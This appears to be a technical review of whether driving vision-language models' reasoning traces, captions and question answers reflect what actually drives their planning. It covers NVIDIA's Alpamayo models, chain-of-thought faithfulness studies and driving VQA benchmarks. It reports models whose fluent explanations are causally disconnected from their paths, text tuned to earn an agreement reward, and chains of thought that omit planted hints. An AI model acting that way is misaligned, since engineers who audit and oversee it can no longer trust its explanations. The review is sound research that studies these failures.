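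Training gives the action expert some incentive to use the text. The expert learns from labelled traces, and the annotator chose the decision in each trace after seeing what the driver did next. A decision such as "Yield to the pedestrian" can therefore contain information about the recorded path that the earlier images lack. This advantage disappears on the road, because the model has to write the trace from the same images and ego history that the action expert already has.

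### Rewarding agreement

In supervised training, the backbone learns to reproduce the labelled trace and then the recorded trajectory, coded as 128 extra tokens. These tokens are used only in training, and the action expert replaces them on the road. NVIDIA found that after this stage the model sometimes named causes that were not in the scene and sometimes planned a path that contradicted its text. In one example, the trace correctly had the car stop and then accelerate, but in the planned path the car stopped halfway and never started again.

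NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning. The model generates several traces and trajectories for the same scene, a reward function scores each one, and training makes those above the group's average more likely. The reward has three parts:

- A large reasoning model grades the trace from 0 to 5 by comparing its decision and causes with the labelled trace.
- A program converts the trajectory into simple motions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the trace, and gives 1 if the two match in both speed and steering. Otherwise it gives 0, including when it cannot interpret the text.
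- A further reward covers the trajectory's physical quality and safety, with penalties for collisions and jerky motion.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
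| With reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With all three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows why well-written reasons are not enough to judge these models by. Rewarding good reasons raised their grade by 45%, but the path matched the text less often than before. NVIDIA itself describes the result as fluent explanations that are causally disconnected from the action.

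Adding the agreement reward brought the score to 0.85 and reduced the trajectory error. Neither reward in that row compares the path with the recorded drive. Presumably one moved the text closer to the labelled decision and the other moved the path closer to the text. If so, the text influenced how the model learned to drive.

The agreement reward checks only whether the text describes the action. The model can earn the full point by adjusting its text to suit a path it would have planned anyway, and nothing requires it to plan differently when someone changes the text. Manalu and colleagues report that the Alpamayo-R1 model they examined had received only supervised training, so it had not been trained with this reward.

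### NVIDIA's own driving results

NVIDIA tested whether reasoning improves planning by fine-tuning versions of the model to produce a trajectory alone, a trajectory after simple motion descriptions, or a trajectory after a full reasoning trace. It compared them using minADE₆, which scores only the closest of six proposed trajectories to the recorded path. This is generous, since a car can follow only one.

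| Output | Held-out scenes, 0.5B parameters | Challenging scenes, 0.5B | Held-out scenes, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m | 0.976 m |
| Motion descriptions and trajectory | 0.821 m | 0.928 m | 0.927 m |
| Full trace and trajectory | 0.794 m | 0.868 m | 0.908 m |

The 0.5B versions in this table also received the planned route, while the 3B versions did not. NVIDIA's headline figure, a 12% improvement on challenging scenes, compares the first row with the last. About half of that gain appears in the middle row, where the model describes how the car will move but gives no reason for it. In the larger model, the middle row accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain. Reasons seem to help, but they account for only part of the improvement, and training experiments on DriveMind, a driving dataset with written reasoning, had less favourable results.

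NVIDIA also ran 75 difficult scenarios in its simulator, AlpaSim. The car left the drivable area in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the version that outputs only a trajectory. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, with stated uncertainties of ±3 and ±2 percentage points. NVIDIA reports this as a 25% reduction, but it amounts to about one of the 75 scenarios. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km. When the count included only close encounters for which the car was responsible, the distance barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 km. The other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car.

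Writing a 40-token trace took 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the whole computation took on a workstation graphics card. The version without a trace took 29 milliseconds. NVIDIA also drove a test vehicle through city streets and reports that it needed no human intervention, but does not give the distance or number of trips.

### Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super

In March 2026 NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model. According to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), it has a newer backbone, Cosmos-Reason2, and its training includes reinforcement learning. It can answer users' questions, work with different numbers of cameras, and follow directions such as turning left in 200 metres. NVIDIA credits reinforcement learning with improving the model's reasoning, its trajectories and the alignment between the two, but the announcement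 contains no scores.

Alpamayo 2 Super, also from 2026, is more than three times as large. It joins a 32-billion-parameter backbone to a 2-billion-parameter action expert and accepts up to seven cameras covering all directions. Besides traces and trajectories, it can output high-level decisions such as "yield", and draw boxes in the images around the objects it mentions. NVIDIA compares it with Alpamayo 1.5:

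| Measure | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| minADE₆ on 1,434 challenging samples | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Reasoning score | 0.414 | 0.433 |
| AlpaSim score on 913 scenes | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

Tripling the model's size reduced the trajectory error by half a centimetre. In NVIDIA's comparison, the highest reasoning score was 0.502, from GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model that was not planning the car's path.

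Alpamayo 2 Super can also write its reasons after the path is known. When it labels new training data, it normally receives the path the car went on to take and writes a reason that fits it. For clips without a recorded future, NVIDIA's instructions are to have the model predict a trajectory, then give that trajectory back to it as if it had been observed. The model can therefore explain the same path twice, in a trace written before the path and a label written after it. Only the trace could have influenced the path, though the two may read alike.

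Readers of such text also need to know which model was driving. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends using the large model offline to teach the smaller models that run in the car and to evaluate their outputs. If the large model explains a path that a smaller one chose, the explanation is a rationalization, even if the large model is good at explaining its own paths.

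### Other routes from text to path

In Alpamayo, the text is one of several inputs to a separate trajectory network, which AutoVLA doesn't have. According to Manalu and colleagues, AutoVLA's language model writes its reasoning and then continues with action tokens from a fixed codebook, each standing for a small movement of the car. It generates each action token as it would the next word of a sentence, with the reasoning as preceding text. This is the most direct of these routes from reasoning to path, although the model still has access to the images.

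ORION's language model answers several rounds of questions about the scene and then produces a special planning token. The token's embedding, a list of numbers, guides a separate planner. The planner does not receive the words, so the text can influence the path only through what the embedding retains of it. Tang and colleagues list ORION's success rate on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive as 54.62%, but that score doesn't measure how much of the text the embedding retains.

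OmniDrive produces both language and trajectories, but its planning head does not take the generated reasoning as an input. By design, p(a | c, x) = p(a | x), so changing the text cannot change the planned path, just as Hint-AD's text cannot change its path.

So a label such as "reasoning VLA" is little evidence that a model's reasoning affects its planned path. OmniDrive's architecture is enough to determine whether it does, but for AutoVLA, ORION and Alpamayo, outside researchers have had to edit the text or the images to measure the effect.

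### The case for traces as an audit tool

These traces can help developers find faults even if the connection to the planned path is imperfect. Suppose a car drives over the crossing without slowing for a pedestrian. If its trace reads "the crossing is clear", an engineer would check perception first. If it reads "yield to the pedestrian", the fault probably lies between the decision and the path. NVIDIA makes this argument for Alpamayo 2 Super and uses the traces in safety validation to see how the model interprets a scene.

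Traces might also support safety cross-checks while the car is moving, a use that *Alpamayo-R1* mentions. A monitoring program could compare the text with the planned motion and with the objects that a separate perception system detects, and raise an alarm when they conflict. The alarm could be useful even if the trace is not faithful, because a model that writes "yield" and plans to accelerate has a fault somewhere. Tang and colleagues add that people can read a trace, check it against traffic rules and correct it during training, which they can't do with a list of internal numbers.

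Raising an alarm about a contradiction requires only a program that can detect one, but tracing a fault to its source requires text that reflects what the planner used. Some technical descriptions assume that the text does reflect this. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the reasoning as readable by humans and correctly reflected in the trajectory that follows, but the prompt it reproduces only instructs the model to output its reasoning before the trajectory.

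In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to this step. A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its answer, such as a driving VLA's reasoning trace. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, it was 17 of 27. In their driving example, a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and the trace reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers would then look for a failure to detect the cyclist, when the fault was in the classification.

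They require a faithful chain to have sound steps, a conclusion that depends on those steps, and all the relevant causes. To check the second requirement, they propose replacing a statement with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant. A driving VLA with p(a | c, x) = p(a | x) fails this test for every statement, because its action does not depend on the chain.

Most of their evidence comes from text questions. In one study they cite, experimenters arranged worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. Models began to favour that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In another study, experimenters planted a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

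Barez and colleagues suspect that the cause is partly how these networks compute. Many components work in parallel, and several may reach the same answer in different ways, while a text can describe only one of them at a time. When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate with a memorised pattern for the digits, but its explanation described the carrying method taught in schools. If one way of reaching the answer fails, another may still work, so deleting a written step often doesn't change the answer. Alpamayo's action expert has this kind of redundancy built in, because it can get information about the pedestrian from the images as well as from the text.

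Zaman and Srivastava (2025) give the best reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They accept that models often don't mention a planted hint in their reasoning, and found this omission in at least 80% of cases with three small language models. But they dispute that it makes the reasoning text unfaithful, because any short account of a large computation leaves things out. When they replaced these supposedly unfaithful chains of thought with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% of cases in one setting. Those chains therefore influenced the answer even though they did not mention the hint.

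They also measured a hint's direct and indirect effects separately. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the chain the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they left the hint out of the question but inserted the chain the model had written with it. If that chain alone makes the hinted answer more likely, part of the hint's influence passes through the text. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for every small model and task, though its size relative to the direct effect varied a good deal.

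This rightly weakens the argument from omissions, because a trace that mentions the pedestrian but not the ego history may be incomplete without being made up. But Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful, and their experiments used text questions with no camera images. Barez and colleagues do not demand a complete record of the computation, and they consider a chain that demonstrably affects the answer better than one that doesn't. They ask for the same kind of experiment as Zaman and Srivastava.

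To measure the direct effect at the crossing, an experimenter would erase the pedestrian from the images, keep the trace "slow down, a pedestrian is waiting", and record the change in trajectory. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter would keep the pedestrian in the images and replace the trace with the one the model writes for the empty crossing.

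## 3D dense captioning and what it shows of the car's perception

3D dense captioning produces a box and a description for every object the system finds, whereas a reasoning trace usually mentions only the one or two things that supposedly decided the action. At the crossing, an engineer could use the boxes and descriptions to check whether the network had found the pedestrian, whatever reason the trace gave.

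### From rooms to streets

*Scan2Cap* (Chen, Gholami and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task for indoor scans made with depth cameras. The system takes a point cloud, a set of coloured points measured in 3D space, and outputs boxes with short descriptions, for example of a round table between two black chairs. It was trained and tested on ScanRefer, a dataset with 51,583 descriptions of 11,046 objects in 800 scans. Earlier captioning systems worked on single photographs, which don't record an object's real size or position.

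*TOD3Cap* (Jin, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) extended 3D dense captioning from rooms to streets. Pedestrians can start walking between frames, while furniture stays still during a scan. A car's six cameras are fixed to the car, so a parked van hides whatever is behind it, whereas a person scanning a room can walk around a chair. Streets also cover a much larger area than rooms, and lidar points are sparse and unevenly spread. When Jin and colleagues trained the original Scan2Cap on street data, training collapsed, and it worked only after they replaced the object detector with their own.

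Indoor research has continued separately. *PVCap* (2026) set records on two indoor benchmarks by training on artificial scenes that combine objects from different rooms.

### How TOD3Cap generates a caption

TOD3Cap is the name of both a network and a dataset. The network first extracts features from the six camera images and arranges them in a bird's-eye-view grid of 200 by 200 cells, where each cell combines the features that belong to its patch of ground. The cells also use information from the previous moment's grid, which helps distinguish a walking pedestrian from a standing one. A separate branch turns the lidar points into a second grid, and a fusion layer merges the two.

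A detection head then searches the merged grid for objects. It outputs a fixed number of proposals, each with a box and a list of numbers representing what the box contains. To write "next to a white van", the system needs to relate the pedestrian's proposal to the van's. A component called the Relation Q-Former does this by letting the proposals exchange information with each other and with the grid.

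Finally, an adapter converts each proposal into a prompt for the language model LLaMA-7B, which generates the caption word by word. Jin and colleagues keep LLaMA's parameters frozen. They train the detector first, then the captioning components, and then both together. During training, LLaMA receives only proposals that match a real object, so it would probably write an equally fluent caption for a box that contains no object.

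For the pedestrian, a caption with all four parts (appearance, motion, environment and relationship) might read: "A pedestrian in a dark coat on the sidewalk is not moving. He is in front of the ego car and next to a white van." The "ego car" is the car carrying the sensors.

### What the annotators described

The dataset covers 64,300 distinct objects in 850 nuScenes scenes. Because both the objects and the car move, each object has a new description for every annotated frame in which it appears, which makes about 1.1 million object views. Each view has roughly two sentences, a raw version and a polished one, for a total of 2.3 million sentences.

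The annotation began with the 3D boxes in nuScenes. A program cropped the camera image around each box, and a vision-language model drafted answers to four questions, such as "What is it doing?" Annotators corrected the drafts while viewing the object's distance, direction and speed on screen. GPT-4 combined the four answers, and three other people had to agree on the result.

Ten annotators worked for about 2,000 hours. If that is their combined time, they averaged around 6.5 seconds per object view, so they must have relied heavily on the drafts or reused text between frames. An average caption has 11.2 words about relationships and only 2.0 about motion, although whether a pedestrian is moving matters far more for planning than what is parked beside him.

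These captions describe what is in the street, including objects a particular car's network would miss. Hint-AD's alignment tasks, by contrast, use the driving model's own detections as the correct answers.

### A score that depends on the box

A good description attached to the wrong place is of little use, so the usual score counts a caption only if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently. The overlap measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. For N real objects and a threshold k, the score is

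m@kIoU = (1/N) × Σ mᵢuᵢ

Here mᵢ is the caption's text score, such as CIDEr, and uᵢ is 1 if the overlap is at least k and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three objects near the crossing:

| Object | Caption score | Overlap | Contribution at k = 0.25 | Contribution at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White van | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pedestrian | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parked bicycle | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |

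The score is (0.9 + 0 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.57 at the lower threshold and 0.30 at the higher one. It would be 0.77 without any overlap requirement.

The requirement is stricter for small objects. A box that is the right size but 35 centimetres too far to one side still has an overlap of 0.70 with a van two metres wide. With a pedestrian 70 centimetres wide, the overlap falls to 0.33, so the caption counts at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5.

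Jin and colleagues add up the results over real objects only, so invented objects don't count against the model. It could confidently caption a pedestrian on an empty pavement without lowering its score.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Jin and colleagues compared their network with indoor systems after giving those systems the same detector and training them on the same data. The table shows CIDEr scores at both thresholds. Vote2Cap-DETR is an indoor system that predicts boxes and captions in parallel.

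| System | Sensors | CIDEr at 0.25 | CIDEr at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan2Cap, adapted | Cameras and lidar | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Vote2Cap-DETR, adapted | Cameras and lidar | 110.1 | 98.4 |
| TOD3Cap | Cameras and lidar | 120.3 | 108.0 |
| TOD3Cap | Cameras only | 96.2 | 94.1 |
| TOD3Cap | Lidar only | 85.3 | 74.4 |

The systems share a detector, so TOD3Cap's lead of about 10 points over Vote2Cap-DETR should come mainly from its captioning components. Small differences should be treated with caution, though, because Scan2Cap's score rises at the stricter threshold, which is impossible under the formula if both figures come from the same predictions. The score also partly measures how well the system writes, since replacing LLaMA with the older GPT-2 lowered the camera-only score from 96.2 to 89.4. Jin and colleagues found that most of the remaining mistakes involved small and distant objects.

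Hint-UniAD later reached 342.6 at the lower threshold, and ALN-P3 did no better in 2025. Ding and colleagues compared Hint-UniAD with a TOD3Cap score of 120.3, which they list under camera input. That score originally came from using cameras and lidar together, so the comparison may have favoured TOD3Cap.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MoT3DVG*, criticise TOD3Cap for labelling objects only as moving or not moving. This is slightly unfair, since some of its captions include "quickly" or "slowly", but none of its published examples describes how a movement changes over time. Their dataset adds 144,568 descriptions of objects' changing direction and speed to nuScenes. Human annotators based these descriptions on each object's path. The dataset is for the reverse task, finding the object that matches a description, and it leaves out static objects, so the waiting pedestrian would have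 no description until he started to walk.

nuScenes has no boxes for traffic lights, buildings or trees, so TOD3Cap has no captions for them. *Extending Large Vision-Language Model for Diverse Interactive Tasks in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes such things in detailed captions for 239,000 images. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) uses captions to improve detection itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash describes rare objects in Waymo's recordings, and training matches the detector's 3D features to those descriptions. The detector can then search for objects without a fixed list of categories.

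*BEV-LLM* (2025) merges camera and lidar features to caption whole views. On shorter, object-focused descriptions, it scored only 6.87% on BLEU-4 but 89.04% on a measure of similarity in meaning. This and the GPT-2 result make it hard to infer better perception directly from a better text score.

### Detecting, describing and using an object

Suppose the car's own network outputs correct boxes and captions for the parked van and the waiting pedestrian, and the car brakes. An engineer might conclude that the network detected the pedestrian, that it described him correctly, and that he was the reason the car braked, but each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

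A correctly placed and labelled box is good evidence that the driving model detected the object, provided the captions come from the model's own features. Hint-AD's captions clearly depend on those features. When Ding and colleagues withheld the tokens for tracked objects, Hint-VAD's captioning score fell from 263.7 to 132.6.

Each detail of the description has to be checked against the recording. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the lidar-only version of TOD3Cap described a construction worker in a green top as a person in a blue shirt. Its input contained only the positions of points, not their colours, so the language model must have filled in a likely colour. BLEU-4 can't replace this check. If a 14-word reference caption ends in "is not moving", a caption that leaves out only "not" still scores 86 out of 100.

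A model can also attach a real detail to the wrong object. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose vision-language models about colours in photographs of three to six similar objects. On average, five open models gave an answer that belonged to another object in the group for 19.84% of questions, and two commercial models did so for 7.55%. About four fifths of the mix-ups involved an object directly beside the right one. The rates may differ for movement or for captioners trained on driving, but if one of two pedestrians standing side by side steps off the kerb, a captioner could similarly attribute the movement to the wrong person.

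Even perfect captions don't show which object affected the plan. Three planners could all come with the same captions and brake in the same way:

| What the planner responds to | Both objects present | Without the pedestrian | Without the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Brakes | Keeps its speed | Brakes |
| Van | Brakes | Brakes | Keeps its speed |
| Ego history | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |

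Both objects are present in an ordinary drive, so an engineer can tell the planners apart only by deleting one of the objects from the planner's input.

*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) cites experiments with PARA-Drive, an end-to-end driving model, in which planning was more sensitive to the outputs of some perception and prediction modules than others. Developers can therefore remove some modules without reducing driving performance in simulation. If one of these modules feeds the captioner, the captions may accurately describe information that the planner hardly needs.

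### When a caption is missing

If the pedestrian has no caption, the network may have missed him, or he may be out of range. Ding and colleagues attribute Hint-VAD's weaker captioning to VAD's perception area of 60 by 30 metres, which leaves out many objects in the TOD3Cap data. If that area is centred on the car, it ends 30 metres ahead, which the car in our example covers in 3.6 seconds.

The network may also have detected the pedestrian with too little confidence. Hint-VAD passes an object to its language model only if the classification score exceeds 0.5. TOD3Cap deletes proposals that overlap others, which could remove one of two people standing close together. Some things, such as the painted stripes, have no category and so get no box or caption, but a planner that uses bird's-eye-view features could still brake because of them. A missing caption therefore doesn't prove that the object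 had no effect on the plan.

It is still an important warning, but the usual score gives it little weight. The TOD3Cap data has about 32 objects per frame, so missing the pedestrian lowers the highest possible score for an average frame by only about 3%, the same as missing a traffic cone. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) instead proposes a critical omission rate, the share of scenes in which the text leaves out at least one safety-critical type of object that is present, such as pedestrians or cyclists. The scene at the crossing would count as a complete failure. However, the rate checks types rather than individual objects, so a caption for one pedestrian can hide the omission of another. The paper also measures the share of mentioned objects that are not in the scene, which would catch the invented pedestrian that the overlap-based score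 ignores.

### Captioners with their own perception

The original TOD3Cap network has no planner, so if a developer ran it beside a driving model, it would report only its own detections. It could miss a pedestrian the car was already braking for.

Ding and colleagues, who class TOD3Cap's text as unaligned, compared the object positions and speeds in it with those from the driving model, UniAD. On average, TOD3Cap's positions were about ten times as far from UniAD's as Hint-UniAD's were, and its speeds about four times as far.

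General-purpose captioners add errors of their own. *BetterCheck* (2025) tested several on images from Waymo's dataset. The open model LLaVA often reported nonexistent fire hydrants and parking meters and missed some real objects, while GPT-4o seemed to make neither kind of error. An engineer who treated LLaVA's captions as what the car perceived would look for faults that the car didn't have.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Unified Modeling of 3D Detection and Spatial Semantic Captioning* that when a large language model generates captions from an existing detector's output, its spatial information often doesn't match the boxes. Their system learns detection and captioning together from a single camera, with captions in Chinese, and achieved the best results on the dataset they built for it. Joint training should make a caption's distance agree with its box, but the captions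 could show something about the car's own perception only if a planner used the same features.

Separate perception is still an advantage for cross-checking, because two captioners that share the same features would be likely to miss the same pedestrian.

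## Visual question answering and what its scores measure

With captions, a user can read only what the captioner happens to output. With VQA, the user picks the subject. If the captions at the crossing leave out the pedestrian, an engineer can ask whether anyone is standing beside the van, and then what the car will do, why, and what it would do if the pedestrian were gone. Each kind of question needs a different check against the planner:

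| Subject | Example | Usual source of the reference answer | Check against the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | "Is there a pedestrian near the van?" | Annotated boxes | Compare with the driving model's own detections, if it outputs any |
| Action | "What will the car do next?" | The recorded drive | Compare with the planned trajectory |
| Reason | "Why is the car slowing down?" | A person's or language model's account | Impossible from a single run, unless the planner logs the rule it applied |
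| Changed situation | "Would the car slow down without the pedestrian?" | A person's or language model's judgement | Delete the pedestrian from the planner's input and run it again |

The last two are connected because a what-if answer can test a stated reason. If the car is slowing because of the pedestrian, it should keep its speed without him, unless something else, such as the van, would have made it brake anyway.

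Some what-if questions are about what would happen on the road, not about the planner. *Robusto-1 Dataset* (2025), which compares people's and models' answers about driving videos from Peru, separates hypothetical questions ("what would you do if?") from counterfactual ones, where the outcome is already known. One of its counterfactual questions is what would have happened if the driver had braked instead of accelerating, or the reverse. The answer depends on what other road users would have done. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) makes such questions checkable by using short episodes in which the other road users follow predetermined behaviour, so researchers can replay an episode with a different action and record the result. Other what-if data lacks such a check. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), researchers prompt a model to invent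 both a what-if question about a driving video and its answer.

### Templates, linked questions and a learned judge

*NuScenes-QA* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 459,941 question-answer pairs, all about the scene, generated from the nuScenes annotations. For each of 34,149 frames, a program lists the objects with their type and status, and uses their bounding boxes to calculate which of six directions one object lies in relative to another. It then fills in 66 handwritten templates. A template with blanks for two objects and a direction could become "What is the status of the pedestrian to the front right of the parked van?", and the program looks up the answer, "standing". Because the answers are so short, accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the program's.

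*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) added questions about the action and linked them in a graph, so that answers about perception lead to questions about prediction, then planning, and finally the car's behaviour and trajectory. At the crossing, a model might first name the pedestrian as an important object, then say whether he could end up in the car's path, then which actions could lead to a collision with him, and finally what the car will do. The nuScenes part has 4,871 frames, with an average of 91 question-answer pairs each. People wrote most of the answers, but a program derives the behaviour answers by sorting the recorded trajectory into one of five speed classes and one of five steering classes.

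DriveLM's other part has 1.6 million question-answer pairs and comes from CARLA, a driving simulator. PDM-Lite, a planner made of handwritten rules, drives the car and sets its speed according to the vehicle in front, pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. The program that generates the answers has a record of which rules PDM-Lite triggered, so when PDM-Lite brakes for a pedestrian, the reference answer can give the planner's actual reason. An annotator who only watches the drive can't be sure of that reason. But a neural network trained on these answers learns to give PDM-Lite's reasons, which may differ from the reasons for the network's own driving.

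Sima and colleagues scored answers about perception, prediction and planning by having ChatGPT compare each one with a reference answer. Their model, DriveLM-Agent, scored 71.4 out of 100 on the nuScenes part without the answers to earlier linked questions and 72.5 with them. Supplying the correct earlier answers raised the score only to 72.9, so the links made little difference to it.

For *LingoQA*, Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 419,900 question-answer pairs about 28,000 four-second clips. They work at Wayve, the London company behind the LINGO driving models. For some of the data, the company's driving operators wrote short notes on events such as braking or changing lanes, and GPT-3.5 turned the notes into questions and answers. For the rest, annotators described three half-hour drives second by second, and GPT-4 wrote the pairs. The operators' notes give reasons from closer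 to the driver than those in BDD-X, which came from onlookers, but they still explain a person's driving. The training questions cover nine abilities, including justifying an action and reasoning about counterfactuals, but the paper does not list counterfactuals among the abilities its test set covers.

Answers in LingoQA average 17 words, which is too long for exact matching to be useful. So Marcu and colleagues trained a small text classifier, Lingo-Judge, which takes the question, a person's reference answer and the model's answer, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is correct. Each of the 500 test questions has two reference answers, and the score is the higher of the two probabilities.

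Lingo-Judge agreed with human verdicts on 95% of held-out answers. Across 17 models, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human ratings, compared with 0.85 for CIDEr. But Lingo-Judge has no access to the video and can score long wrong answers too highly. It gave the model Fuyu 45.4%, while human raters gave it 17.7%.

The early results left a lot of room for improvement:

| Question set | Trained model without images | Best early model | Upper reference point |
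|---|---|---|---|
| NuScenes-QA (accuracy) | 53.4% | 60.4% | 84.3% for a model given the correct object labels |
| LingoQA (Lingo-Judge) | 38.8% | 60.8% | 96.6% for people |

GPT-4V scored 59.6% on LingoQA without any training on it. People who saw one frame instead of the video dropped to 81.8%, partly because they mistook parked cars for traffic. *Hints of Prompt* (2024) later reached 64.6% on LingoQA in one of its test configurations.

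### Guessing from the wording

Suppose a test contains 100 questions of the form "Is there a pedestrian near the van?" and the correct answer to 80 of them is yes. A program that always outputs "yes" scores 80% without using the images. A model that scores 85% may therefore have gained only five points from the images.

*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), an audit of questions about traffic videos, defines two measures. The blind gap is accuracy without video minus the accuracy of random choice, here 80 − 50 = 30 points. The visual gain is accuracy with video minus accuracy without it, here 85 − 80 = 5 points.

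The real figures for NuScenes-QA are remarkably close to this example. Qian and colleagues trained one model on the questions alone, and their best model overall used cameras and lidar:

| Question type | Question only | Cameras and lidar | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 79.6% | 85.4% | 5.8 |
| Counting | 17.2% | 22.2% | 5.0 |
| Object type | 42.0% | 54.3% | 12.3 |
| Status | 51.3% | 60.6% | 9.3 |
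| Comparison | 66.9% | 69.7% | 2.8 |
| All | 53.4% | 60.4% | 7.0 |

Qian and colleagues call the dataset balanced and treat the seven-point difference as proof that a model needs visual information to do well. That proof seems weak, since a model can answer more than half the questions correctly from their wording alone. Balancing the answers over a whole dataset doesn't prevent guessing if, for instance, most questions about cars have the answer "yes" and most about buses have the answer "no".

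Hint-VAD, LMAD and ALN-P3 score 50.5% to 52.9%, below the question-only model. The comparison isn't exact, because Ding and colleagues trained Hint-VAD on several tasks at once, while the question-only model was trained on just this one. Still, a half-point lead among such systems is poor evidence that one of them perceives the street better.

Wording can also give away the answer to a "why" question. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering*, trained a car to drive in CARLA by reinforcement learning, and then trained a separate network to justify five kinds of action. They annotated 250 frames for training, 50 per action, and tested the network on 100 others:

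| Question: why is the car... | Annotated reason | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| going straight? | The road is clear | 20 of 20 |
| turning to the left? | The road bends left | 0 of 20 |
| turning to the right? | The road bends right | 20 of 20 |
| turning left at a T-junction? | Nothing on the right, so the turn is safe | 20 of 20 |
| turning right at a T-junction? | Nothing on the left, so the turn is safe | 20 of 20 |

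The network answered 80% of the questions correctly. But each question has its own wording and only one correct answer, so a list of the five question-answer pairs would have scored 100% without any images. The network scored lower because it mostly treated left bends as right bends.

It is also doubtful that these reasons explain the car's actions. The car followed a route computed in advance, and the inputs described in the paper are points on that route and the car's own position, heading and speed, with no information about obstacles. The car presumably turned left at the T-junction because the route went left, whatever was on the right. Atakishiyev and colleagues themselves warn that explanations produced independently of the driving agent may not reflect its real decisions. They suggest testing with misleading questions, such as asking why the car is turning right when it is turning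 left.

### Tests with missing or corrupted images

The simplest way to test how much a model depends on the images is to remove them. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, did this with 12 vision-language models on DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 question-answer pairs adapted from DriveLM. In the original data, "going straight" was the correct answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour. Xie and colleagues balanced how often each answer was correct before testing.

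They then replaced the images with black ones. These are the results for some of the models on perception questions with three options, where random choice would score about 33%:

| Model | Normal images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People scored 93.3% with normal images. GPT-4o's result is more striking because Xie and colleagues had favoured questions that it could answer correctly from a single frame. The questions themselves can provide clues, since they often name the camera and the object's position in the image, and some directions of travel are more likely than others at a given position. GPT-4o's 59% isn't evidence that it used the images, because it scored the same without them. It may still use them when it has them, since it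 could be getting different questions right in the two conditions.

On four-option questions about the car's behaviour, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with images and 24.0% without. It was already at chance with the images, so removing them could hardly lower its score, and the small difference is less informative than it looks.

Scores for open-ended answers also fell little without images. GPT-3.5 graded GPT-4o's answers about planning at 75.8 out of 100 with images and 73.2 without. For a DriveLM model trained on driving questions, the grades were 68.7 and 65.2. Advice such as keeping a safe distance suits most streets, so a grader that compares texts can easily reward it. The grading also favours written explanations. Human participants, who only picked an option, scored 47.7 on the perception questions even though they got 93.3% of them right.

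Xie and colleagues also tested 15 kinds of image corruption, including snow, an obstructed lens and failed cameras. People's scores on behaviour questions fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. When the question mentioned the corruption, GPT-4o and several other models lost accuracy, sometimes because they replied that the image was too degraded to tell. A safety driver would want such a reply, but multiple-choice scoring counts it as an error.

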